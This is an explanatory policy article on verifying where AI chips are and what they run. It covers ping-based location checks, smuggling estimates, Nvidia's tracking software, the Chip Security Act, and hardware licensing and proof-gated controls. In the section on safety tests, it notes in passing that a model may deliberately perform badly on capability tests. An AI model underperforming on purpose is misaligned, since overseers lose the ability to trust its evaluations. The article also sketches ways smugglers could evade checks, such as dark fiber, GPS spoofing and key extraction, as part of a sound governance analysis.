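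*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes between showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country and finding out where it is. Delaying replies doesn't help a smuggler pass the first check, because a slow reply fails to show that the chip is outside the country. Delays do make the chip harder to locate, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that they would probably leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which could alert a regulator.

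### Fast cables, nearby borders and GPS

The physical guarantee holds only if the regulator assumes that signals travel at the speed of light. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower, so a regulator might find that each millisecond of round-trip time usually corresponds to only 50 kilometers, and use that figure for tighter estimates. IAPS warns that an attacker could beat such estimates with dark fiber, a private line that avoids the usual congestion and detours. With a straight fiber to Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen could reply in 26 milliseconds. The regulator would conclude that the chip was within 1,300 kilometers of Singapore and wrongly clear it. Assuming the speed of light would give a limit of 3,900 kilometers, which correctly allows for the chip being in China.

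Using the speed of light is safer but requires more servers, especially near China. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, including the time the chip takes to sign the number. Every extra millisecond of signing adds 150 kilometers to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

IAPS puts the usual accuracy of GPS at 3 to 100 meters, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometers for timing. But GPS receivers need a clear signal from satellites, which they often can't get inside a data center. A GPS receiver also works out its own position and reports it, so an owner can fake the location by feeding it false satellite signals, with equipment that costs as little as $200. Estimates based on nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers are accurate to between 50 and 500 meters, but they rely on insecure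 public networks and usually require an antenna on the chip, whereas timing probably requires no new hardware.

### How many chips smugglers move

The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as many as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers contained in early 2026. A chip often passes from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

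The total amount of smuggling is very uncertain. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have used statistical models to estimate the rest. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is.

The documented cases are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the proper credentials. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.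 At the price the universities and institutes paid, 450,000 chips would be worth almost $14 billion, about a thousand times as much as the 50 shipments.

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the press has linked to possible diversion. Huang said in his written testimony that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Sellers have to make such judgments from paperwork and interviews, and a location check would give them evidence that doesn't depend on the customer's honesty.

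### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough assessment of these checks. It evaluates whether each method's results are verifiable, whether the method is accurate and secure, and whether regulators can repeat it.

The study covers five categories of method, according to Tavenner's interview with one of the researchers: physical inspections on site, inspections of chips mailed in by the owner, video inspections, inventory management tools that companies use to track their chips, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the surrounding network, and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

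The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, comparing what each of the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This makes sense because an inspector has to travel to a site for every check, while a server that can time one chip can time thousands more at little extra cost. CSET expects this advantage to matter more as the number of chips grows, but would still use inspections to follow up on suspicious pings.

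The result holds in every scenario, so it probably doesn't depend on one unlucky assumption. But the simulation compares pings only with inspections, not with other ways of spending the same money, such as hiring more investigators. Pings could outperform inspections in every scenario and still be a poor investment if smugglers learned to get around them. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that limit their net value and that it thinks others have largely overlooked. It thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added expense would deter.

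Pings reveal little during shipping and storage because a chip can't reply while it is switched off in a crate, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out. US authorities have used a cruder method at that stage, secretly putting tracking devices in selected shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters story carried by Harapan Daily, *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*.

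A smuggler can also keep a chip off the internet once it reaches China. The regulator then gets no reply, which is a useful lead only if somebody knows that the chip exists, who is responsible for it and where it should be. CSET would therefore make one organization responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after several resales. The organization could be the chip's designer, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

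Even with such records, someone has to sort through the failed checks. If 100,000 chips are all where they should be, but poor connections keep 1% of them from replying quickly enough, the system would wrongly flag 1,000 chips. Chips in the same building share a connection, though, so those 1,000 might all be in one or two data centers, and a single visit could clear hundreds of them.

### What the checks would cost

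Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a basic, purely software-based system to confirm that chips are outside restricted countries would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET is less optimistic and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial," but it recommends a different system, a centralized one with certified operators and inspectors who follow up on leads.

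Neither judgment suggests that money is the main obstacle. At the $30,000 per chip that Chinese universities paid, $1 million buys about 33 chips. A $100 million system would cost as much as about 3,300 chips, less than 1% of the estimated number smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If the government values each chip it keeps out of China at the market price or higher, the system would have to prevent only a small part of the smuggling to be worth more than it cost. Whether it could prevent that much depends on how easily smugglers can avoid the checks, which is harder to estimate than the price of servers.

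### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Companies could offer location checks without waiting for a law. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. Nvidia introduced similar software that year, called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

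On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US to use the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join Nvidia's monitoring program to become official partners. Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are where they are allowed to be.

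Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, so software of this kind works at a substantial scale. But those GPUs are only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The deployment also mostly covers customers who have cooperated, so it provides little evidence of how well the software would work if an owner tampered with it.

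A company that buys chips to smuggle them has no reason to run the software honestly, or at all. The requirement still gives Nvidia some leverage over customers who want to keep buying. If a neocloud has bought 10,000 chips and only 8,000 report from its data center, Nvidia can ask about the other 2,000 before it ships any more. But Nvidia also profits from the next sale. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Huang similarly concedes in testimony that no company can stop smuggling alone.

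### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make some kind of check compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the act's main provision, which would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the act becoming law, on every covered chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

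The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Pings are one option, but periodic audits at the customer's site would also count, and Newsroom America lists statements from companies as another. The act could therefore take effect without any chips using pings. The provision covers only verification, so it would not require a chip to stop working in the wrong country.

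CSET would similarly let companies try different methods at first, before BIS decides whether to mandate one, but only methods that meet CSET's four criteria. For now, only pings and physical inspections do. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that audits described only as "periodic" might be predictable, and an owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the day. That worry about inspections is reasonable, and it is a reason to prefer pings, which a server can send at any time. Rehman also objects that the 2026 version has longer deadlines than the original.

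Supporters and critics disagree about who should hold the data. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, said that under the 2025 version, companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would limit what the government learns, but it would also rely on each company to report its own problems. If a chip changed hands three times, it might not be clear which company was responsible, which is why CSET wants one organization to be responsible.

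The chip industry has opposed the act. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected that the act's tracking requirements are untested and perhaps infeasible. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes another letter, in which the association and other industry groups called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. According to Transformer, Nvidia is concerned that foreign customers would stop trusting its chips.

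Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, reports that Nvidia expressed a different view in private. According to Foster, Nvidia's staff said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. This is one lawmaker's recollection, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. But Nvidia has made a location tool compulsory for some of its customers, which supports Foster more than the association and makes it difficult to argue that location checks are infeasible. The association's word "untested" is still fair as a description of whether the checks can be made secure against determined smugglers.

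The act is not yet law. It is one of three chip security bills that senators have considered adding to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December 2026.

### Approved chips and remote customers

Even a perfect location check leaves a large gap, because people can use chips remotely. Suppose a Malaysian company installs 16,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur with US approval, then rents them for eight weeks to a developer in Shanghai. Every chip would pass its location checks while the developer completed a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same size as the earlier example. A finished model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each would take up 800 gigabytes, which an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit a second could send to Shanghai in less than two hours.

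At the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing, its chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were already using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant, according to BIS (2026), to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This license is legal permission to export or use the chips, not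 a file that the chips check.

The same rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. It exempts sales to qualifying companies with US headquarters if the seller reports them. A location check would help here, since a chip approved for Malaysia should stay in Malaysia. Showing that it has stayed there is harder than showing that it is outside China. In the Kuala Lumpur example, an 8-millisecond reply to Singapore was fast enough to rule out China but not Indonesia, so a regulator would need servers closer to the chips.

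To enforce the rule on remote access, a regulator has to know who the customer is, who owns the customer, and how much computing it has used. A ping provides none of this information. Usage metering could provide the amount of computing if the data center kept a separate count for each customer. To identify the customer and its owner, the regulator has to rely on contracts, payment records and corporate registries, and a developer could try to conceal its identity by using a front company. A content-level proof wouldn't reveal the customer either.

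Ownership can determine whether chips need a license, even when nobody is using them remotely. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance issued on May 31, 2026, which confirms that a 2023 license requirement still applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever those subsidiaries operate. Two neighboring data centers in Frankfurt could therefore return identical pings, even though one needs a license because its parent company is headquartered in Beijing.

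In the opposite case, a chip is in China legally but the wrong person might use it. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some advanced chips to go to China under certain conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount that the seller ships to US customers for use in the US. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. For these chips, a ping from Shanghai is not evidence of a violation, and the regulator depends on the Chinese company's own screening.

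Nvidia says it is applying the new remote access rules worldwide and supports legislation that would give them explicit authority in statute.

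## Which governance goals each control can serve

Whether a control is good enough depends on the rule it has to enforce. For example, a ping can't reveal who is using a chip, but enforcing a ban on shipping chips to a particular country doesn't require knowing that. If a permitted workload and a forbidden one would produce the same signal, no control that relies on that signal can enforce the rule. The table applies this shared-signal test to seven goals. The first two need no evidence about content, the next two can rely on a count or another outward sign, and the last three concern content itself.

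| Goal | Least intrusive signal that suffices | What a cruder control gets wrong | Content check, if the goal needs one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from a country or buyer | Location for a country, ownership records for a buyer | A ban on sales to a whole region also blocks honest buyers | Not needed |
| Halt all large-scale AI work quickly | Power supply, or an end to license renewals | Cutting the power also stops small users and non-AI work | Not needed |
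| Cap the size of training runs | Operation count, added up across all the chips in a run | A cap on each chip stops small runs along with large ones | Only for data from outside, which auditors can inspect |
| Allow inference but not training | Traffic between groups of chips, or power use | An operation count is the same for both | Lists of approved programs, so far only on paper |
| Require safety tests or approved data | Records of tests and files, with some of the work repeated | Count and location don't change if the developer skips a test | Partly: file lists are easy to check, but good tests are scarce |
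| Ban a training method | The program's code and the origin of its data | Blocking the arithmetic also blocks permitted training | Human review only |
| Prevent misuse of a deployed model | The user's identity and purpose, which a chip can't observe | Blocking the model also blocks legitimate users | None for intent; chips could only confirm that filters are running |

### Keeping chips from a country or a buyer

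A location check is enough to enforce a ban on chips in a particular country. A proof about the program would add nothing, because it stays valid wherever the program runs. Without location checks, governments tend to use broader rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that the US extended its chip restrictions to several more countries because it feared that chips sold there would end up with Chinese companies. With a location check, an honest buyer in one of those countries could show that its chips had stayed there. If a rule depends on who the buyer is, the regulator also needs ownership records.

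Location checks can't show whether chips that stop responding have been destroyed or hidden. Suppose a government reports that a warehouse fire destroyed 5,000 chips. If the report is true, the chips will stop responding to pings, but they will also stop if the government has moved them to a secret data center with no internet connection. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and propose expiring licenses as a remedy. The regulator can stop issuing licenses for those 5,000 chips without finding out what happened to them. Any hidden chips will then shut down when their current licenses expire. This has no effect on an honest government, because its chips are already gone.

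### Halting everything

A rule that stops all large-scale work doesn't depend on what any program is doing. The simplest method is to unplug the data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as highly feasible within a year, and outsiders could confirm it from the site's power use. But unplugging the site also stops any ordinary computing there, so the study recommends building separate data centers for AI.

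Licenses would allow a more selective halt, because a regulator could keep renewing them for hospitals or small clusters, but they take longer to work. If each chip holds a week-long license and the expiry times are spread evenly, a tenth of the chips will stop within 17 hours and half within three and a half days. A large training run would probably stall early, since its chips have to work together, while copies of a model that serve customers would stop one by one. If owners had four weeks of licenses in reserve, no chips would stop for four weeks. The millions of AI chips already in use don't check licenses, so halting them quickly still means cutting the power.

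*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a narrower halt, a rule against developing or widely deploying one particular model while its risks are unmanageable. On the same chips, a job using the dangerous model and a job using a harmless one can have the same location, metered usage and license, so the regulator would have to identify the model. A hash of the weights would identify it only until the developer changed a single weight. To recognize a modified copy, the regulator would need a secure record of how the developer produced each version from the previous one.

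### Capping training and allowing inference

Usage metering can reasonably stand in for a cap on training runs, as long as someone adds up usage across the right chips and tracks data that comes in from outside. Aarne and Petrie point out that a limit on a country's total data center computing would be even simpler, since it would only require tracking chips from the factory onward. But such a limit would be a poor substitute for a cap on individual runs. A country allowed a million H100s could use them all to train one model, performing about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

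Allowing inference while forbidding training is harder, because both can use the same chips in the same building for the same number of operations. The most useful difference between them is how much the chips have to communicate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. Operators could do this with special networking equipment, and inspectors could confirm it through visits and cameras without seeing any code.

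Suppose traffic leaving a pod is limited to 1 megabyte a second. A pod that answers customers' questions at 20,000 tokens a second, with four bytes per token, needs less than a tenth of that limit. But if several pods train copies of a model with 400 billion weights, they have to exchange and combine their adjustments to every weight. At two bytes per adjustment, a single exchange would involve 800 gigabytes and take more than nine days. A pod that trained alone for nine months would perform only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

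The same limit would block some permitted work, such as generating video, which sends out far more data than generating text. It would also fail to prevent some training, because a developer could fine-tune an existing model inside one pod. If better methods cut the traffic between pods a hundredfold, each exchange would take about two hours, and a developer could make thousands in nine months.

Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem for the pods, because generating the practice attempts is inference. Traffic and power readings cannot show whether a pod is generating text for customers or for a model in training, so a regulator has to find out where the text goes.

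Content checks could be more precise, but they are further off. An international authority could approve specific programs, such as one that runs a particular model on a particular type of server, and chips could refuse everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take two to five years. The reverse approach is to block only backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. The paper rates its feasibility as low and estimates that it would take two to 15 years. This approach may be impossible, since backpropagation uses much the same arithmetic as other programs.

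### Safety tests, approved data and banned methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* shows how a regulator might turn broad goals into checkable rules. For example, "test models for dangerous capabilities" becomes a requirement to run specified tests each time training has used a certain amount of computation. Checking any such rule mostly involves establishing which models, data and code the developer used, and then examining them.

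A regulator that requires tests can usually wait until training is over, because a developer who skipped them still has the model and the regulator can insist on testing it before deployment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if secure chips are scarce, governments could use them just to test finished models. The regulator then has to compare hashes of the weights to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this will take one to four years. It gives a more pessimistic view of the tests themselves, because developers may not know what to look for and a model may deliberately perform badly.

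Approved data is different because a small violation can matter. Suppose ten of a developer's 10,000 training files contain instructions for making weapons. An inspector who opens 100 files at random has a 90% chance of missing all ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to open about 2,600. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that its methods could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it.

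A chip could compare the hash of every file with a list of approved files before reading it. A proof that a program reads only files on the list would achieve the same thing and need only a short specification. Somebody would still have to screen the files before approving them, but only once, on ordinary computers, before training began. Of the rules considered here, restricting programs to approved files is the strongest reason to use a proof-gated workload.

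Banning a training method is the hardest goal to serve. Suppose a treaty prohibits reinforcement learning but allows ordinary training on text. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the weights by *r* × *g*, where *r* is the attempt's reward and *g* is the change that would make the model more likely to write that attempt again. If successes have a reward of 1 and failures a reward of 0, the failures don't change the weights, and the successes change them exactly as ordinary training on a file of those successes would.

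The banned method differs from the permitted one only in that the model wrote the text itself, so a chip that checked every multiplication in the update could not tell them apart. A log of where data came from would show who wrote the text if the model wrote its attempts on chips that keep such logs, but not if the attempts arrived as a file from elsewhere. Banning the arithmetic itself would stop all training.

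For now, people can enforce such a ban better than chips can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could start reading developers' code within one to two years, and that whistleblower programs could start in less than a year. Engineers generally know which method they are using, even if the company calls it something else.

### Misuse of a deployed model

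Even a perfect proof of what a chip computed can't show whether someone followed a rule about intent, because a defender and an attacker can run the same search for security holes. Aarne and Petrie conclude that flexHEG can't simply detect malicious use and block it.

Counting doesn't help either, because misuse can take few chips. A model with 400 billion weights fits on two servers with eight H100s each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and it acknowledges that a powerful model may not need that scale to be dangerous.

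Chips could still make misuse more difficult. With confidential computing, a developer could release a model's weights only to chips that run an approved filter on prompts and answers. This would require attestation but not a deductive proof. Aarne and Petrie suggest that simple detectors on the guarantee processor might recognize some types of risky biological data. They also suggest requiring operators to use a minimum amount of computing to supervise each model. This rule would be easy to verify because it only requires counting the computing used, but an operator could meet it with a useless supervisor.

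These measures cover only the copies of a model that run on chips with the control. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, the model can run freely on chips without it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, verifying how people use a model requires knowing about every running copy and confirming that each has the required oversight. The most promising approach it describes is to keep the weights inside a few closely guarded data centers.

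### Proof beforehand or evidence afterward

Sampling, logs and audits are enough when a violation takes up a large part of the work, leaves evidence, and can still be corrected when an inspector finds it. Skipped safety tests usually meet these conditions. A few forbidden files may not, and a violation by a government that doesn't care about getting caught does not. In those cases, hardware that prevents the workload from starting is worth having.

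Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of treaty. In one, chips only report what they have done, and governments respond to violations. In the other, every chip enforces a shared set of rules. Enforced rules make it harder for a country to leave the treaty suddenly. But if one country secretly found a way around them, its rivals' chips would still be restricted while its own were not, and the rivals might need a long time to remove the restrictions. If chips only report, every country can respond as soon as it detects a violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the reporting treaty to be more stable in most cases, but not if breaking the rules for just a few hours could give one side a decisive advantage.

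The argument is about rivals with similar power, so it has little bearing on the relationship between a regulator and a company. But it counts against building a treaty around proof-gated chips, at least until governments are confident that nobody can defeat the gate.

### How four analyses rate the controls

The main policy analyses measure readiness in different ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from November 2024, estimates how long each mechanism would take to design and deploy if governments acted with the urgency the US showed after the September 11 attacks. A rating of "high" means no major technical obstacle remains, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Most of these estimates are low-confidence. Ansari instead rates the most advanced publicly documented version of each mechanism.

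*Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on interviews with 18 experts and sorts verification methods into six layers: security features in chips, taps on the network, sensors for signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. Aarne and Petrie mostly ask what flexHEG could achieve if it worked.

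All four see a role for on-site people such as inspectors. They also broadly agree that location checks are closer to ready than most controls built into chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates pings as highly feasible in two to four years. Ansari calls the software version near-term but says a tamper-resistant one needs more research. Nvidia's tool has since shown that the software version works when customers cooperate.

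The licensing ratings differ partly because one covers firmware and the other covers dedicated hardware, which would take longer to build but be harder to break. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates licenses added to existing chips through new firmware as medium feasibility, with a timeline of one to three years. It adds that a state could very probably defeat them unless cameras monitored the chips. Ansari places licenses enforced by dedicated hardware among the ideas with no working prototype.

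The control most like a proof-gated workload is a chip that runs a job only after someone has approved it, and sources disagree on how to rate it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives it medium feasibility and a timeline of two to five years, the same as flexHEG. Ansari puts a related idea, training runs that several parties must sign before they start, in the lowest category, "speculative", partly because nobody has worked out who would hold the keys or what would happen if one party didn't respond. In both versions, someone examines the workload and signs it without a machine-checked proof, and the examination could require a lot of access to the developer's algorithms.

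The analyses also disagree about how well training can be recognized from outward signs. Ansari considers this deployable today where cloud companies cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that a state would fool such methods by accepting a slowdown of about 20%. The 2026 experiments suggest that prediction was too pessimistic, though nobody has repeated their results in a working data center against a determined opponent.

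### How far to trust the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is the most skeptical about chip security. It expects that attackers could defeat the relevant features in current and next-generation AI chips. It cites a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in similar Intel and AMD technology. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper says separate monitoring devices could avoid these problems because they can be simple and both sides can examine them.

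*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the same doubts but proposes addressing them with physical access. If inspectors and cameras can confirm that nobody is opening the chips, the chips don't have to be as secure. Ansari is less worried about attacks on individual chips, since even a state would struggle to open thousands of them one at a time. He thinks the greater danger is a backdoor added during design or manufacturing, which would affect an entire production run.

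Aarne and Petrie would look for such backdoors by closely examining one in every thousand finished devices. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, there would be a 63% chance of examining at least one of them, though the examiner would still have to recognize the flaw. Aarne and Petrie also think governments would still need a registry and random inspections for flexHEG chips, because early enclosures will be too easy to defeat. By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that with good flexHEG chips, governments might not need to know where the chips were.

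How much to trust these controls depends on who might try to defeat them. For domestic rules, Ansari recommends starting with cloud companies' records, identity checks on customers and attestation, since a company that breaks into its own chips risks prosecution. For a treaty between the US and China, the skeptics have the stronger case, because a government would not risk prosecution by breaking into its own chips.

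### A license with three conditions

Regulators could get more from simple controls by combining them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a chip's license renewal could depend on its location, its activity reports, or whether snapshots of its memory match the work its owner declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar design, in which chips slow themselves down unless they regularly receive confirmation that their owner is following the rules.

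Suppose the company with 16,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur is doing an eight-week training run under licenses that each last a week. Before renewing a license, the regulator requires ping replies that rule out every forbidden location, signed operation counts from all the chips, and an auditor's report. The auditor repeats a random sample of the week's training and collects the results of any safety tests that were due.

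Suppose the company secretly sells 2,000 of the chips abroad. A location check would reveal that they had gone but couldn't stop them from working. A license with no conditions would stop them only if the regulator had some other reason to refuse renewal. If renewal requires passing a location check, the chips stop when their current licenses run out. Even if every chip had a full week left, together they could perform less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

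Suppose the company keeps all its chips but uses a quarter of their computation to train a second, secret model. The auditor's samples all match, because the declared run is real. The meters show about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the week, while the declared run accounts for only 2.9 × 10²⁴. The company says the difference is recomputation, which the meters alone can't rule out. The auditor can test this by repeating a sample on the same type of chip, whose meter shows how many operations the declared work takes. Over eight weeks, the hidden quarter would come to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost twice the estimate for training DeepSeek's V3.

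The third case is a developer who skips a required safety test. The pings and counts would look normal. An audit would reveal the missing test, but the developer could ignore the auditor and finish the run. If license renewal depends on the test results, training stops within about a week. Day-long licenses would stop it sooner, but the regulator would have to issue almost 900,000 of them over the eight weeks.

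The scheme could also stop an honest company. If a network fault delayed replies from 1% of the chips, 160 would fail the location check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, first with a request for clarification, then with an investigation or a temporary pause. The regulator could issue one-day licenses for the 160 chips while it investigated.

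The conditions are not fully independent, because they share a weak point in the chip's private key. Someone who extracted the key could fake both the pings and the count, then send the new license to the real chip in another country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a system is about as strong as its weakest part, because that is where a cheater will attack.

Suppose three checks each have a 20% chance of missing the same violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If all three rely on the same keys, and there is a 5% chance that the company has extracted them, the chance of missing the violation is at least 5%, however many signed reports the regulator adds. A camera in the data center or a meter on its power supply would help more, because neither depends on those keys.

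## Who can refuse permission, and what each control reveals

In the three-condition scheme, the regulator is supposed to renew a license whenever the company meets the conditions, but the chip checks only for a valid signature and can't force the regulator to renew. The regulator could also stop the chips by withholding licenses over a trade dispute or a grudge. The choice of control therefore also depends on how much power it gives its operator and how much of the owner's work it exposes.

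### Discretion and fixed rules

Aarne and Petrie call licensing "discretionary" because the authority can single out one user's chips. Licensing is also hard to escape because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out, an owner could block a signal telling a chip to stop but can't forge a permission the authority has withheld.

Sharing the power to issue licenses would limit abuse. A chip that accepts a license from any one of five governments stops only if all five refuse, but if all five must sign, any one of them can stop it.

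A proof gate applies the same rule to everyone, so a government that dislikes a company can't reject that company's valid proof. Whoever writes and updates the specification holds the power instead. Aarne and Petrie warn that a rule could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses. The rule would be neutral as written, and every chip would apply it correctly.

A location check or a reporting meter doesn't have to block anything. Aarne and Petrie argue that such controls hardly add to governments' power, since owners know what they are proving and can refuse. But Nvidia requires cloud companies outside the US to use its location tool, and a company that refused could lose its supplier. For now, Nvidia makes that decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia's new compliance chief will answer to Huang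 and the board.

If a location check includes a cutoff that stops a chip unless a landmark server answers it, whoever runs the servers can disable the chip by not answering. To limit this power, the chip could send anonymous requests or accept answers from servers in several countries, although an operator could refuse to answer anonymous requests. According to Reuters, Representative Foster originally planned a bill that would have tracked chips and prevented unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act keeps the tracking but rules out requiring a kill switch.

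Owners could also restrict themselves. In a "binding commitment", an owner locks its chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and proves to others that it has done so. Two rivals could take turns committing a small share of their chips, so that neither has to go first with all of them.

### What leaves the machine

The table shows what an outsider learns from an ordinary version of each control and from the most private version that designers have proposed.

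| Control | Ordinary version | Most private version | Who can stop the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline license | Which chips ask for licenses, and perhaps how they were used | Only which chips receive licenses | The issuer, for any reason |
| Usage meter | Each chip's activity over time | "The total is below the limit" | Nobody, unless there is a cap |
| Location ping | Each chip's maximum distance from a server | "This chip is in a permitted area" | Nobody, unless there is a cutoff |
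| Memory snapshots | Parts of the model, with the code and data | Nothing, unless an incident unseals the logs | Nobody directly |
| Proof gate or other local content check | The program, if an outsider checks it | "This work follows the rules" | Whoever writes the rules |

Rohlf (2024), a critic of hardware controls, expects licensed chips to report their use to the issuer. Offline licensing doesn't require such reports, and Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licenses through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. But they also see a reason to ask for reports, because if a license grants a number of clock cycles, an owner can leave chips idle and save the unused allowance for later.

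CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that pings locate a chip to within about 50 miles. At the speed of light, that requires a reply within about half a millisecond, so only a server very close to the chip could locate it that precisely. A chip can reveal less about its location by waiting before it replies. In the Kuala Lumpur example, a reply after 8 milliseconds put the chip within 1,200 kilometers of Singapore. If the chip waited another 4 milliseconds, the limit would be 1,800 kilometers, which would still rule out China.

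A control that examines programs can reveal less than one that counts operations. A flexHEG could examine the work locally and export only a signed statement that the chips had followed a set of rules up to a certain date. From ordinary meter readings, a competitor could learn when a training run started, how often it failed and when it ended. Memory snapshots are more intrusive than metering, because they can expose a company's most valuable secrets to an auditor.

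With local checking, a regulator could test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer couldn't train the model to pass because it would never see the test questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* cites a prototype that does this with existing confidential computing.

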